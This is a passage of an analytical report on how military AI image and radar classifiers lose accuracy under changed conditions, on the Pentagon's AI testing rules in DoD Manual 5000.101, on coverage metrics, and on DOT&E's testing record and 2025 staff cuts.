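The public evidence from military users is thinner. In December 2021 the news site Defense One reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, about an experimental targeting program. Its developers had trained it on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25% of the time, compared with its own estimate of 90%.

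The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so Simpson's figures can't show which change lowered the accuracy. The angle is a plausible cause, given that ConvNeXt scored 21.3% at the steepest angle in ATRNet-STAR. The false confidence may have been worse for users than the low accuracy, because an analyst who trusted the 90% figure would have had little reason to check the answers.

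Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to find objects in drone and satellite imagery, had a similar problem with weather. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in snow. Snow may also make tanks harder for people to recognise, so without a figure for soldiers in snow, it is unclear how much of the drop was specific to the software.

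Both accounts are press reports that give neither the number of images nor a margin of error, so they are better evidence that such drops happen than of their exact size. The public record is fuller for operational tests of mine-hunting systems, which also have to pick out objects in cluttered sensor data.

### Shifts that nobody named

Keydel and colleagues listed viewing angle and obscuration among the shifts in 1996, and almost thirty years later these caused the largest drops in accuracy in ATRNet-STAR. Researchers knew from the list where to look, but they had to run tests to learn how large the drops would be. A new polarisation lowered the best classifier's accuracy by about 12 points, and new directions around the vehicle lowered it by about 67.

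The 1996 list did not include a change in the open ground behind the vehicle. The background stayed the same between the public training and test images, so the standard test couldn't reveal that networks were using it. Researchers discovered the problem by removing the vehicle or swapping the background clutter. These checks help even when testers can't predict the next environment, because they show whether a classifier depends on something other than the target. But testers still have to suspect the background before they know to run such a check.

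The average performance loss across tested shifts can be a poor estimate of the loss from an untested one. If ATRNet-STAR had tested every shift except new directions, its best scores would have averaged 62.6%, but the best score for new directions was 29.0%. Even a better average would describe only the kinds of shift that researchers thought of and could stage, which are not a random sample of what a military unit will meet.

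The five shifts in ATRNet-STAR were also tested one at a time, so the results don't show how a classifier would do in a wood, at a steep angle and from a new direction all at once. Novak and colleagues' results for the Humvee suggest that testers shouldn't estimate the combined loss by adding up the separate ones.

Some conditions hardly varied. The drone collected most of its images between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., in light wind and without rain or snow. The researchers recorded this, so a careful user can see that the dataset provides little evidence about wet ground or a snow-covered truck. Other constant conditions may have gone unrecorded because nobody thought they mattered.

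A classifier that can label a target "unknown" offers some protection, since its designers don't have to list every possible surprise. But its ability to reject unfamiliar targets also depends on the conditions. In 1997, Novak and colleagues' classifier rejected the unfamiliar Humvee in 77% of the sharpest images and in 9% of the blurriest.

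## How the Pentagon's rules for testing AI handle changed conditions

The Pentagon's rules for testing AI require some of the precautions that the public radar benchmarks lack, such as test data that developers never see. The main document is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which DOT&E issued for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as vehicle classifiers do. In July 2026 the manual was still on the official list, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, with no amendments. (The Pentagon now calls itself the Department of War.)

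### Four datasets

The manual divides the data for an AI model into four sets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train the model on it | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Developers check the model's progress and tune its settings | Developers and testers |
| Test | Both sides measure what the finished model can and can't do | Developers and testers |
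| Independent test | Testers judge how the model performs in operations | Testers only |

Developers who can see a test set may fit their model to it without meaning to. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a classifier, each of which would be right 80% of the time in the field, and keeps the one that scores best on 200 test images. If the versions make their mistakes on different images, the winner will score about 85% on average on the test images, but about 80% on 200 images that played no part in the choice.

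The independent set can't share any item with the other three sets. This separation alone would be a weak safeguard, as the repeated vehicles and backgrounds in MSTAR showed. The manual therefore also requires examples unlike the training data, and the set must allow for erroneous inputs.

Testers also need images from familiar conditions so they can compare the model's scores on familiar and new ones. If every image came from a new place and the model scored 50%, they couldn't tell whether the new place caused the errors or the model was poor everywhere. The manual doesn't fix the proportions of familiar and new images, so an overall score means little unless testers also report the two scores separately.

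Testers build the independent set from existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning, so at first it may lack conditions the planners overlooked. Testers can add these once units have met them in the field. New items also replace those that developers have learned about indirectly from earlier results. The manual lists expanding the set among the things that model testing "may include", so testers aren't strictly required to expand it, but every test strategy must describe how they will develop and maintain it.

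A growing test set makes versions of a model harder to compare. Suppose version 1 scores 90% on 1,000 images. Version 2 scores 91% on the same images and 60% on 500 harder ones that testers added later. Its overall score is about 81%, so the better version looks worse unless testers also report its score on the original images.

### Checking whether the data match the field

Testers must also define what counts as an adequate test. The manual gives two example measures but sets no minimum value for either. One is how much the test data differ from the training data. If they hardly differ, a good score is weak evidence that the system will perform well in a new environment. But images from an irrelevant place also differ from the training data, so a large difference doesn't by itself make a test adequate. The other measure checks whether the combinations of features that occur in the operational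 environment also appear in a dataset.

Combinations matter because a model can handle two conditions separately and fail when they occur together. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, cite an accident in which a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. Images of white trucks and images of bright skies might not have helped if none showed both. Kuhn and colleagues also point out that the standard tests for life-critical aviation software, which exercise the conditions and decisions in the code, don't suit neural networks, where the input is what matters.

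Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a number, the combinatorial coverage difference:

coverage difference = combinations in the field data that are absent from the training data ÷ all combinations in the field data

Here is a small example with three recorded features:

| Dataset | Ground | Weather | Radar angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Desert | Clear | Shallow |
| Training | Desert | Clear | Steep |
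| Training | Desert | Snow | Shallow |
| Training | Forest | Clear | Shallow |
| Field | Forest | Clear | Shallow |
| Field | Forest | Snow | Shallow |
| Field | Forest | Snow | Steep |

Every value in the field images also occurs in training, so checking one feature at a time reveals no gap. But the field images contain seven different pairs of values, and three never occur in training: forest with snow, forest with a steep angle, and snow with a steep angle. The coverage difference is 3/7 (43%) for pairs and 2/3 (67%) for combinations of all three values.

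The result also depends on the direction of the comparison. Five of the nine pairs in the training images never occur in the field, but this doesn't disadvantage a unit that works only in the forest.

DOT&E has helped pay for CODEX, a software package that calculates such measures and grew out of trial code for Project Maven. Freeman and Kerr (2024) describe it in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems*.

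### An experiment with images of aircraft

Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, tested the measure on a real change of location. They trained a neural network to recognise aircraft in about 22,000 images from Southern California, then applied it to about 10,000 from Northern California. For each image they recorded 12 properties of colour and brightness and sorted each property into three levels. Pairing each level of each property with the correct answer (aircraft or no aircraft) gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible combinations.

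The northern images contained 67 of these combinations, eight of which were absent from the southern images, a coverage difference of 12%. All eight involved aircraft, half in dark images and half in images with strong variation in colour or brightness. Only one of the 60 southern combinations was absent from the northern images, a coverage difference of 2%.

The network was right on 93% of the northern images, 5 points short of the 98% the researchers wanted. The problem arose only in the direction with the larger coverage difference. This fits the theory, but one pair of regions isn't enough to establish how much a given coverage difference will reduce accuracy.

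The researchers then used the gaps to choose new training data. They moved 157 northern images with missing five-way combinations into the training set, and accuracy on the remaining northern images rose to 97%. Moving the same number of random images raised it to 95%. However, the first method also removed unusual and probably difficult images from the test. If the network had been getting all 157 wrong, removing them alone would have raised its score by about 1.5 points, most of the two-point advantage.

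Cody and co-workers also tried a version of the manual's other measure, the distance between a neural network's representations of the two sets of images. Among the northern aircraft, those the network missed lay farther from the southern images than those it recognised. But the average distance from north to south was only slightly larger than that between random parts of the southern set (12.1 against 11.8), so an alarm based on the average could easily have missed the problem.

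Later research has had mixed results. In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, Cody and Freeman (2023) acknowledged that the usefulness of coverage measures had depended heavily on the dataset. They trained a representation that keeps different classes farther apart and found that, in six public datasets, the measures then separated correct from incorrect answers better.

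The basic measure also counts every gap equally. In ATRNet-STAR, a viewing direction missing from the training data lowered accuracy far more than a missing polarisation did. The measure counts a combination as covered if it appears in a single training image, although Freeman and Kerr describe an extension that records how often each combination occurs. The calculation also can't include features that nobody recorded. A large coverage difference is therefore a good reason to run more trials, but more trials may still be needed when the difference is small.

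### The model, its hardware and its users

A model that scores well on its own can still fail inside a vehicle or a headquarters. The manual requires testers to evaluate the model together with the system's other components and its users. If engineers compress a model to run on a smaller computer, for example, testers must consider how the compression affects its performance.

Changes in hardware can also create an environmental shift, even if the system stays in the same place. Freeman and Kerr describe a simulation of a camera that feeds images to an object detector. Damaged pixels, a dimmer lens or a change of resolution altered the system's performance, although the software was meant to stay the same. A test with a new camera may therefore overstate how well the system will work for a unit whose camera has spent two years in the desert.

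Testers also have to find out whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside its expected conditions, and whether they notice when it behaves unexpectedly. This can matter as much as the model's accuracy. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 40% of snow images. If analysts catch three-quarters of its mistakes, 10% of the images are still mislabeled, but if they catch only a quarter, 30% are. Analysts are more likely to miss mistakes when the program is overconfident, like the one General Simpson described.

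### After a system enters service

Conditions keep changing after the test. The manual requires test organisations to enable "timely detection of data drift", meaning changes over time in the data that reach the model. The programme manager must decide in advance which changes will trigger a new operational test. These are likely to include a new sensor, a new source of data or a new enemy tactic. The manual gives no numerical triggers, so a programme could choose criteria too loose to ever lead to a retest.

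Software can detect some kinds of drift by comparing new inputs with old ones. It would detect snow, but not the enemy's use of captured trucks, because the trucks look the same as before. To detect that change, someone has to check a sample of the model's answers against the truth, which a unit in combat may not learn for weeks.

Testers must also support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode when a problem appears. Returning to an earlier version works well for a faulty update but does little when the environment changes, because the earlier version probably handles snow no better than the current one. In that case a safer mode, such as leaving the identification to an analyst, is the better choice.

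### The guidebook for developmental testers

In February 2025 a different Pentagon office published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises the government teams that test AI during development. It starts from the premise that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict, small changes in the input can change those outputs, and developers alter the configuration so often that testers struggle to generalise from any one test.

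The manual addresses such problems mainly through withheld data and continued monitoring. The guidebook puts more weight on testers joining a project early, so that they can help write testable requirements and influence how units will use the system. It also recommends formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system has a certain property.

Involving testers early can expose a weakness while it is still easy to fix. But testers who have worked beside developers for years may come to share the developers' assumptions about which conditions matter. The manual's independent dataset offers some protection against this, provided that people outside the development team choose its contents.

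### Generative AI and the 30-day rule

The manual does not apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. DOT&E plans to update the manual when test procedures for these kinds of AI mature. The manual nevertheless tells testers to plan for hallucinations, the false or nonsensical content that generative models sometimes produce. The guidebook also leaves generative AI testing to future editions. The general rules on operational testing still cover generative systems, but testers have to apply them without AI-specific procedures.

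The military began using AI before the procedures were ready. In May, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models had 1.3 million users. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude to help generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets on the first day of its campaign against Iran.

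In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth set a much faster pace in the Department of War's AI strategy (2026). He told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's adoption of AI, to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and he made the ability to do this a "primary procurement criterion". The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

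The board can't waive the statutory test of a major weapon programme, although Congress exempted many software programmes from a separate test in December 2025. Most of the manual's procedures, such as the four datasets and the drift checks, are the department's own rules, so the board could presumably waive them. But under the manual, only DOT&E's director can grant exceptions for systems the office oversees, and it is unclear whose decision would prevail if the board and the director disagreed.

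Thirty days may be enough to run a new model on a dataset that testers have already prepared, but trials with a real unit take longer to arrange. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department now has eight suppliers of frontier models for its most highly classified networks. If each released a new model every three months, testers would face one about every 11 days.

### The arguments about speed

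Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that the department can't rely on models that are months or years old. The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also treats use as a source of evidence, because operators can report problems within days and suppliers can correct them. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, complained in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* that the department had never deployed AI to its full potential.

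Delay can lead to avoidable mistakes. Suppose the old model makes mistakes in 10% of a unit's tasks and the new one in 5%. A unit with 1,000 tasks a month would make 300 avoidable mistakes during six months of testing. But this is true only if the new model is better at the unit's own tasks, and in ATRNet-STAR the best classifier under familiar conditions was not the best in new scenes. Feedback from users would eventually reveal such a problem if they could recognise the mistakes, but by then the mistakes would have affected the first users.

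Kane and Chaudhry agree that the department needed to remove old barriers, but they object that it didn't build up its capacity to evaluate models at the same time. They argue that haste may even slow adoption, because operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and then stop using it. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*, accepts that some experimental projects may not need formal testing. But Khlaaf considers commercial models riskier than purpose-built military ones and thinks testing is essential when commercial models are used for critical national security problems.

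The manual already offers a partial answer by basing the amount of testing on risk, though the 30-day rule does not distinguish between models in this way. Under the manual's principle, a model that drafts memos could go to users within a month, while one that helps choose targets would wait for a fuller test.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, directed agencies to make frontier models available "without delay" and gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. Kane and Chaudhry objected that it named no office responsible for assurance and directed no funding to it. They are right about the funding, but the memorandum does name the officials who must produce the test methods.

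An audit that month, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, supported the concern about capacity. It examined the department's programme for the responsible use of AI, which the Chief Digital and AI Office runs. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The office had then filled only three of its ten authorised posts for the programme, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Under the manual, the office issues the department's guidance on testing AI, though the programme's staff don't conduct operational tests. DOT&E, which would have to write the missing procedures for generative AI, has also lost staff.

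The auditors also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. Without such monitoring, a unit may not find out that conditions have changed until the system fails.

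## The record of the testing offices

DOT&E and the service test agencies have judged hundreds of systems since 1983. Their record might show how well operational tests predict performance in service. Testers can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an unfavourable verdict on a system that later serves its users well, and a miss is a favourable verdict on a system that then fails. The verdicts are fairly easy to count, but counting the errors is much harder because it requires knowing how each system performed after its test.

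### How many systems pass

In 2007 the Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers, why so many systems were doing badly in their first operational test. The board's *Developmental Test & Evaluation* (2008) reports that testers had rated about half of the programmes that completed such a test since 2000 as ineffective, unsuitable or both. Most of the trouble was with suitability, especially reliability. Navy testers saw the same pattern in 264 test events between fiscal year 1999 and May 2007. DiPetto's *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results* (2008) reports that, for some types of equipment, as many as 80% of systems failed on suitability.

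The newest figures come from DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The table compares them with the Navy's averages, the figures in DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal year 2023, and an older DOT&E count based on its reports to Congress since 1983.

| Systems counted | Effective | Suitable |
|---|---|---|
| DOT&E reports to Congress, from 1983 to the 2000s | not given | 103 of 144 (72%) |
| Navy test events, 1999 to 2007 | 86% | 67% |
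| DOT&E evaluations, 2016 to 2024 | 89 of 167 (53%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| DOT&E evaluations, 2023 only | 11 of 17 (65%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| DOT&E evaluations, 2025 | 4 of 11 (36%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |

The table's rows count different things, so the pass rate may not have fallen as steeply as it seems. The Navy counted test events, and one programme can have several. DOT&E now also rates some systems "partially" effective and doesn't count them as passes. In 2025 it rated four systems partially effective and only three not effective. One system in 2023 could complete its missions only when no enemy was contesting the area. An earlier director might have called such a system effective with limitations. In fiscal year 2004, DOT&E found two of 14 systems not effective and seven not suitable, which is closer to the recent record than the percentages in the table suggest.

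The 2025 figures also cover very few systems. If the rates of the previous nine years still applied, results this low or lower would occur by chance about 20% of the time for effectiveness and 6% for suitability.

The percentages also leave out systems that testers couldn't judge. In 10 of its 28 system evaluations in 2025, DOT&E lacked the data to assess effectiveness, suitability or survivability (whether a system withstands attack). It rated 16 of 26 tests fully adequate. Some of the others fell short because units received the system before any operational test, or because the version tested didn't match the one in the field. The pass rate among the remaining systems is too high if the services rush their weakest systems into use this way, and too low if they rush their most promising ones.

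### Why reliability is so often the problem

The Defense Science Board blamed decisions made long before the tests. From about 1980, the services had practised "reliability growth", which means testing a system from the start of development, finding what breaks and fixing it at once. They largely dropped this in the mid-to-late 1990s, while Congress was cutting the workforce that managed weapon programmes. The Army's developmental testing organisation went from 1,836 soldiers in 1991 to 61 in 2007. The board concluded that no amount of testing would make up for neglecting reliability in design.

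The longer record supports only part of this explanation. DOT&E reported in 2013 that 75 of 135 systems (56%) had met their reliability thresholds in operational tests since fiscal year 1997, compared with nearly 64% between 1985 and 1996. But its analysis of reliability over the whole period found no statistically significant decline. Military systems were often unreliable before the 1990s reforms and remained so after the board's report. *Summary of the National Research Council Report on "Reliability Growth"* (Fries, Cherry et al., 2015) states that half of the 52 major systems DOT&E reported on between 2006 and 2011 fell short on reliability.

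Before an operational test, each service reviews whether the system is ready. The Defense Science Board found that these reviews usually identified the system's shortcomings, and that the officials in charge mostly knew it might fail. They rarely postponed the test, because money was short, long-term upkeep had low priority and units wanted the equipment. A low pass rate therefore partly reflects how often the services test systems they know might fail.

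DOT&E surveyed programmes for its 2013 report and found that 50% met their reliability thresholds in the initial operational test and 72% did so in follow-on tests after fielding. Engineers had often fixed faults between the tests, so the improvement doesn't mean the first verdicts were wrong.

### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York was an armoured anti-aircraft gun with two radar-aimed 40-millimetre cannon and a crew of three. The Army wanted 614 of them, at a cost of about $4 billion, to protect its forward units from helicopters and attack aircraft. To save time and money, it let the competing manufacturers trade away some requirements and planned only a short test that combined developmental and operational goals. Army testers listed many deficiencies but did not analyse what would happen if the Army fielded the gun with those faults, or how much better it was than the weapons it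 would replace.

Much of the argument in Washington was about the contract. GAO testified in 1984 on how well the gun was meeting 26 performance specifications. According to Defense Media Network, Congress then allowed the programme to continue only if the Pentagon certified that the gun met or exceeded them. Defense Media Network also reports that most components except the radar worked more or less as intended but did not work well together. As with the P-8A, meeting the specifications would not have shown whether the system could do its job.

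Representative Dennis Smith accused the Army of faking some results, including in tests where it had fitted target drones with radar reflectors. The reflectors alone don't prove this, because a small drone returns a weaker echo than a full-sized aircraft, and a reflector can make it a more realistic target. A reflector makes the test too easy only if the drone's echo becomes stronger than the real aircraft's, so a test report should give both figures.

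In 1985 the Army ran a much more extensive evaluation, in which crews fought mock battles against aircraft and fired at drones. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger cancelled the programme that August, after deciding that the improvement the gun offered was not worth its cost. Babbitt, Muckler and Seven (1989) later used data from the evaluation to study how well the gun suited its crews.

The cancellation was probably a success for operational testing, as people often say, but no unit ever took the Sergeant York to war, so nobody can compare the verdict with the gun's performance in service. The case is better evidence about the earlier tests, because the Army had kept buying the gun for years without finding out from them whether it improved on what units already had.

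### The Predator drone

The Predator's test led to the opposite outcome. Air Force crews put the unmanned surveillance aircraft through its initial operational test in October 2000, and the following year DOT&E found it "not operationally effective or suitable". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* lists some of the reasons: the drone located targets inaccurately, its communications were ineffective, and fairly mild weather, including rain, limited its use. Inside Defense reported that Air Force testers disagreed with the overall verdict and considered the programme troubled but still effective and suitable enough.

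By then US forces were using the Predator in Afghanistan, and it became one of the best-known weapons of the following decade. If we judge the test only by whether the Predator proved useful, the failing result was a false alarm.

The answer is less clear once the conditions are included. DOT&E had tested the Predator as an unarmed surveillance aircraft. Developers first launched Hellfire missiles from one in 2001, and *RQ/MQ-1 and MQ-9 Predator UAV* reports that forces were soon using them in operations. The test hadn't covered this mission. AccessWDUN reported that many of the known flaws remained and that users worked around them, for example by flying only in perfect weather. The Pentagon also acknowledged losing about 20 Predators, most of them over enemy territory, but it could tolerate these losses more easily than losses of piloted aircraft.

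DOT&E's specific findings therefore held up better than its overall verdict. The testers were right that rain was a problem, but the aircraft was still valuable on clear days. Thomas Christie, the director who signed the report, had acknowledged the Predator's military value. A commander in Afghanistan would have learned much more from the list of conditions than from the verdict "not operationally effective".

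### A mine-hunting sonar

For mine-hunting systems, "false alarm" can also mean, more narrowly, a harmless object that the system labels as a mine. The Navy's AN/AQS-20A is a towed sonar that searches the seabed and the water above it. Software picks out echoes that might be mines, and sailors review them. In its annual reports in the mid-2010s, DOT&E wrote that the sonar exceeded the Navy's limit on false classifications per unit of area in some search modes but not others. Crews choose the mode based on the depth and where they expect to find mines.

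The seabed can change the result even if the software treats each object the same way. Suppose a sonar correctly labels 90% of mines and mistakes 5% of rocks for mines. In an area with 10 mines and 100 rocks, it gives 9 correct contacts and 5 false ones. If there are 2,000 rocks instead, the false contacts rise to 100. The crew must investigate every contact, so a search that is practical over smooth sand may take far too long over rock. In practice the error rates change as well, because rocks can hide mines and some rocks look more like mines than others.

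Testing only over sand could lead the Navy to approve such a sonar and discover its limits later, while testing only over rock might lead it to reject a sonar that works well in most harbours. A single pass-or-fail verdict can't describe performance over both seabeds. This sonar's later history doesn't settle whether DOT&E was right about it, because the later results come from a changed system. In 2016 the Navy cancelled the unmanned vehicle meant to tow the sonar, mainly because the vehicle broke down far too often, and continued to develop the sonar for use with other craft.

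### The M16 rifle

The M16 rifle, which predates DOT&E, is the best-known case of a weapon that did well in trials and then failed in use. In 1962 the Pentagon's research agency supplied South Vietnamese units with about 1,000 AR-15s, the design that became the M16, and the units sent back enthusiastic reports. In 1966 and 1967, American soldiers in Vietnam found that their M16s jammed in combat.

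Several things had changed since the early trials. The Army had switched to a different propellant. Many soldiers had no cleaning kits or too little training in cleaning the rifle, and the chamber had no chrome plating to protect it from corrosion in the humid climate. A House subcommittee led by Richard Ichord concluded in 1967 that the new propellant was the main cause of the malfunctions and that test data had not justified the switch.

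The early trials were wrong only if their favourable result was meant to cover any propellant and any standard of maintenance. The troops in 1962 may have been right about the rifles and cartridges they had. The Army's mistake was to rely on the trial result after changing the ammunition.

The M16 rifle's failures had a long political effect. In a letter to the Pentagon, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) counts them among the scandals that led Congress to create DOT&E. During Christie's Senate confirmation in 2001, Senator Warner told him that the country did not need another problem like the M16, according to DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* that year.

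### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

To measure false alarms properly, the services would have to field every system that failed its test, without repairs, and record how it performed, which they have good reasons not to do. Suppose testers find 50 of 100 systems unsuitable. The services cancel 5, repair 35 and field the other 10 unchanged, and 6 of those 10 serve well. Commanders chose those 10 because they believed the systems would be useful anyway, so the 60% success rate can't be taken as the false-alarm rate for all 50. Nobody learns how the other 40 would have performed in their original form, so anywhere from 6 to 46 of the 50 unfavourable verdicts (12% to 92%) could have been false alarms.

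Misses are easier to observe in principle, because systems that pass usually go into service. But a missile defence or a torpedo may never face the enemy it was built for, in which case nobody learns whether it would have failed. When a system fails in use, its configuration, crew and mission may all differ from those in the test, as with the M16. Cases also become famous because they are dramatic, so four well-known systems can help explain how verdicts go wrong but cannot be used to estimate how often they do.

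A fairer check would compare results condition by condition. If testers reported that a drone could not work in rain, users could record how it performed in rain, provided that they kept the same version and sometimes flew it in bad weather. Even this evidence would be patchy, because commanders will rarely risk an aircraft just to collect data.

### Whether testing delays programmes

Programme managers have long complained that operational tests slow them down. GAO reports that 79 major programmes expected in 2025 to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first usable capability, compared with 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019. Programmes often cite problems found in testing as a reason.

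Gilmore answered such complaints in a December 2011 article, *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition*. He reviewed dozens of delayed programmes and concluded that the main causes were problems with the systems and with their management and funding. Tests revealed many of these problems, but difficulties in running the tests caused relatively few of the delays. His successors have taken a similar view. In the *Director's Introduction* to DOT&E's 2024 report, acting director Raymond O'Toole wrote that complexity can cause significant delays even when everyone follows the process correctly.

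Gilmore's office had an obvious interest in this conclusion, which depends partly on how analysts assign blame for delays. Suppose a test reveals a faulty pump. Engineers need six months to replace it, and the programme then waits three months for a unit and a test range to become free. A manager may say that testing delayed the programme by nine months. Gilmore would attribute six of them to the pump, and this seems right, since the pump would have failed in service too. Testing did cause the three-month wait. If an earlier test could have found the fault at the design stage, the test schedule is also partly to blame for the other six months.

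The strongest criticism is about timing. The Defense Science Board wrote in 2008 that separate planning for developmental and operational tests lengthened programmes and raised their costs. It also found that some operational testers assumed they could use only data from their own tests. For a later study, the Pentagon asked the Board to look for ways to make testing faster and more efficient (Defense Science Board 2024). GAO recommends involving testers early. According to Senator Warren's letter, GAO found this practice largely missing from the Pentagon's policies for most of its weapon spending.

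The board described how the Army shortened tests for equipment it was rushing to Iraq and Afghanistan. Testers worked up to 24 hours a day, six days a week, and cut back on trials in cold and tropical conditions. Cutting those trials back may have been sensible for units going to a desert, but it left the Army with less evidence about how the same equipment would perform elsewhere.

Hegseth's preference for speed extends beyond AI to weapons in general. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He argues that troops are in more danger if they wait years for a weapon than if they receive one with some faults. This is sometimes true, as the Predator showed. But users could work around the Predator's faults because they knew about them, and they can't work around faults that haven't been discovered.

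### The May 2025 order

Hegseth had already reorganised DOT&E on 27 May 2025, when he ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30 and end all contractor support within seven days. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) notes that the services keep their own test teams. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office cost about $377 million a year to run, according to CBS News.

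Most of the contractor support came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre that also managed the Pentagon's raw test data. When the work stopped, DOT&E's staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months, while many of them were taking over programmes from colleagues who had left.

News reports and auditors give very different figures for the size of the office before the order:

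| Starting count | What it includes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | Authorised civilian posts, filled or vacant | Senator Warren's office, from GAO's audit |
| 118 | Civilian employees | CBS News |
| 106 | Civilian posts with someone in them | Breaking Defense |
| 94 | 82 civilians and 12 service members | Military Times |
| 89 | Authorised civilian posts, listed by area | GAO |

Some of the differences are easy to explain. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) shows that the first and third counts differ by 20 vacancies. The count of 94 includes service members. The order allowed 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, so total staff fell from 94 to 46, which matches early reports of a cut of just over 50%. Authorised civilian posts fell by 76%, from 126 to 30.

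The gap between 126 and 89 is harder to explain, since both figures come from the same GAO audit. GAO's table arranges the old posts under the office's new structure, so it may leave out posts in areas that the reorganisation abolished.

### What the auditors found

GAO published its audit on 30 June 2026. The office had recovered to 45 authorised civilian posts by January, but unevenly. In the GAO table, cyber testing posts fell from 10 to 5 and then rose to 9, while land systems posts fell from 19 to 4 and then rose only to 5.

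The number of programmes the office oversaw also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 from 2021 to 2024. Staff cuts may have contributed, but according to Military Times (2026), some programmes had finished testing, others had merged or ended, and DOT&E had decided that some no longer needed its oversight. DOT&E says it selects programmes based on their cost, the level of interest from Congress or the Pentagon, and whether a weapon is critical to a mission or changes one significantly.

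Counts of the programmes on the oversight list also vary. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025) reports a fall from 251 programmes to 152. The list changes during the year, as DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for 2022 notes, and it had 173 programmes on 30 September 2025. The XM7, the Army's new rifle, was among the programmes that lost operational test oversight.

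The list of programmes shrank, but the staff shrank proportionally more. On GAO's count of 89 civilian posts before the order, the number of programmes per post rose from about 3.0 to 3.8. Starting from 126 posts, it rose from 2.1 to 3.8. Neither comparison includes the lost contractors. DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. There were particular gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and defending against it.

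The action officers also feared that the services could avoid tests the law would otherwise require by using the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast route that lets programmes skip some of the usual steps. Only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on DOT&E's list in February 2026, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them.

The reorganisation also replaced the office's deputy directors, who were senior executives roughly equal in standing to a two-star general, with lower-ranking staff who had no supervisory authority. Testers may now find it harder to get a general to listen when they report that a favoured programme has failed.

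GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes but concluded that the cuts increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. It identified no case in which this had happened, but that is weak reassurance so soon after the cuts. A new weapon may take years to reach units, and a shortfall that no tester recorded may show up only in combat. The poor pass rates of 2025 don't show any effect of the order either, because that fiscal year ended only four months after it and DOT&E had based many of its verdicts on earlier tests.

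### Congress's response and the missing reports

Members of both parties questioned the order. Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said it would amount to reversing a policy set by Congress. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, called it "reckless and damaging". In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties, including money for research centres to support it. Lawmakers also told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but it had not done so by May 2026.

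On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon removed the links to DOT&E's annual reports from the office's website, which had listed every report from 2000 to 2025. According to *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, the Pentagon feared that adversaries could use AI to exploit the information, and readers now need a special access card.

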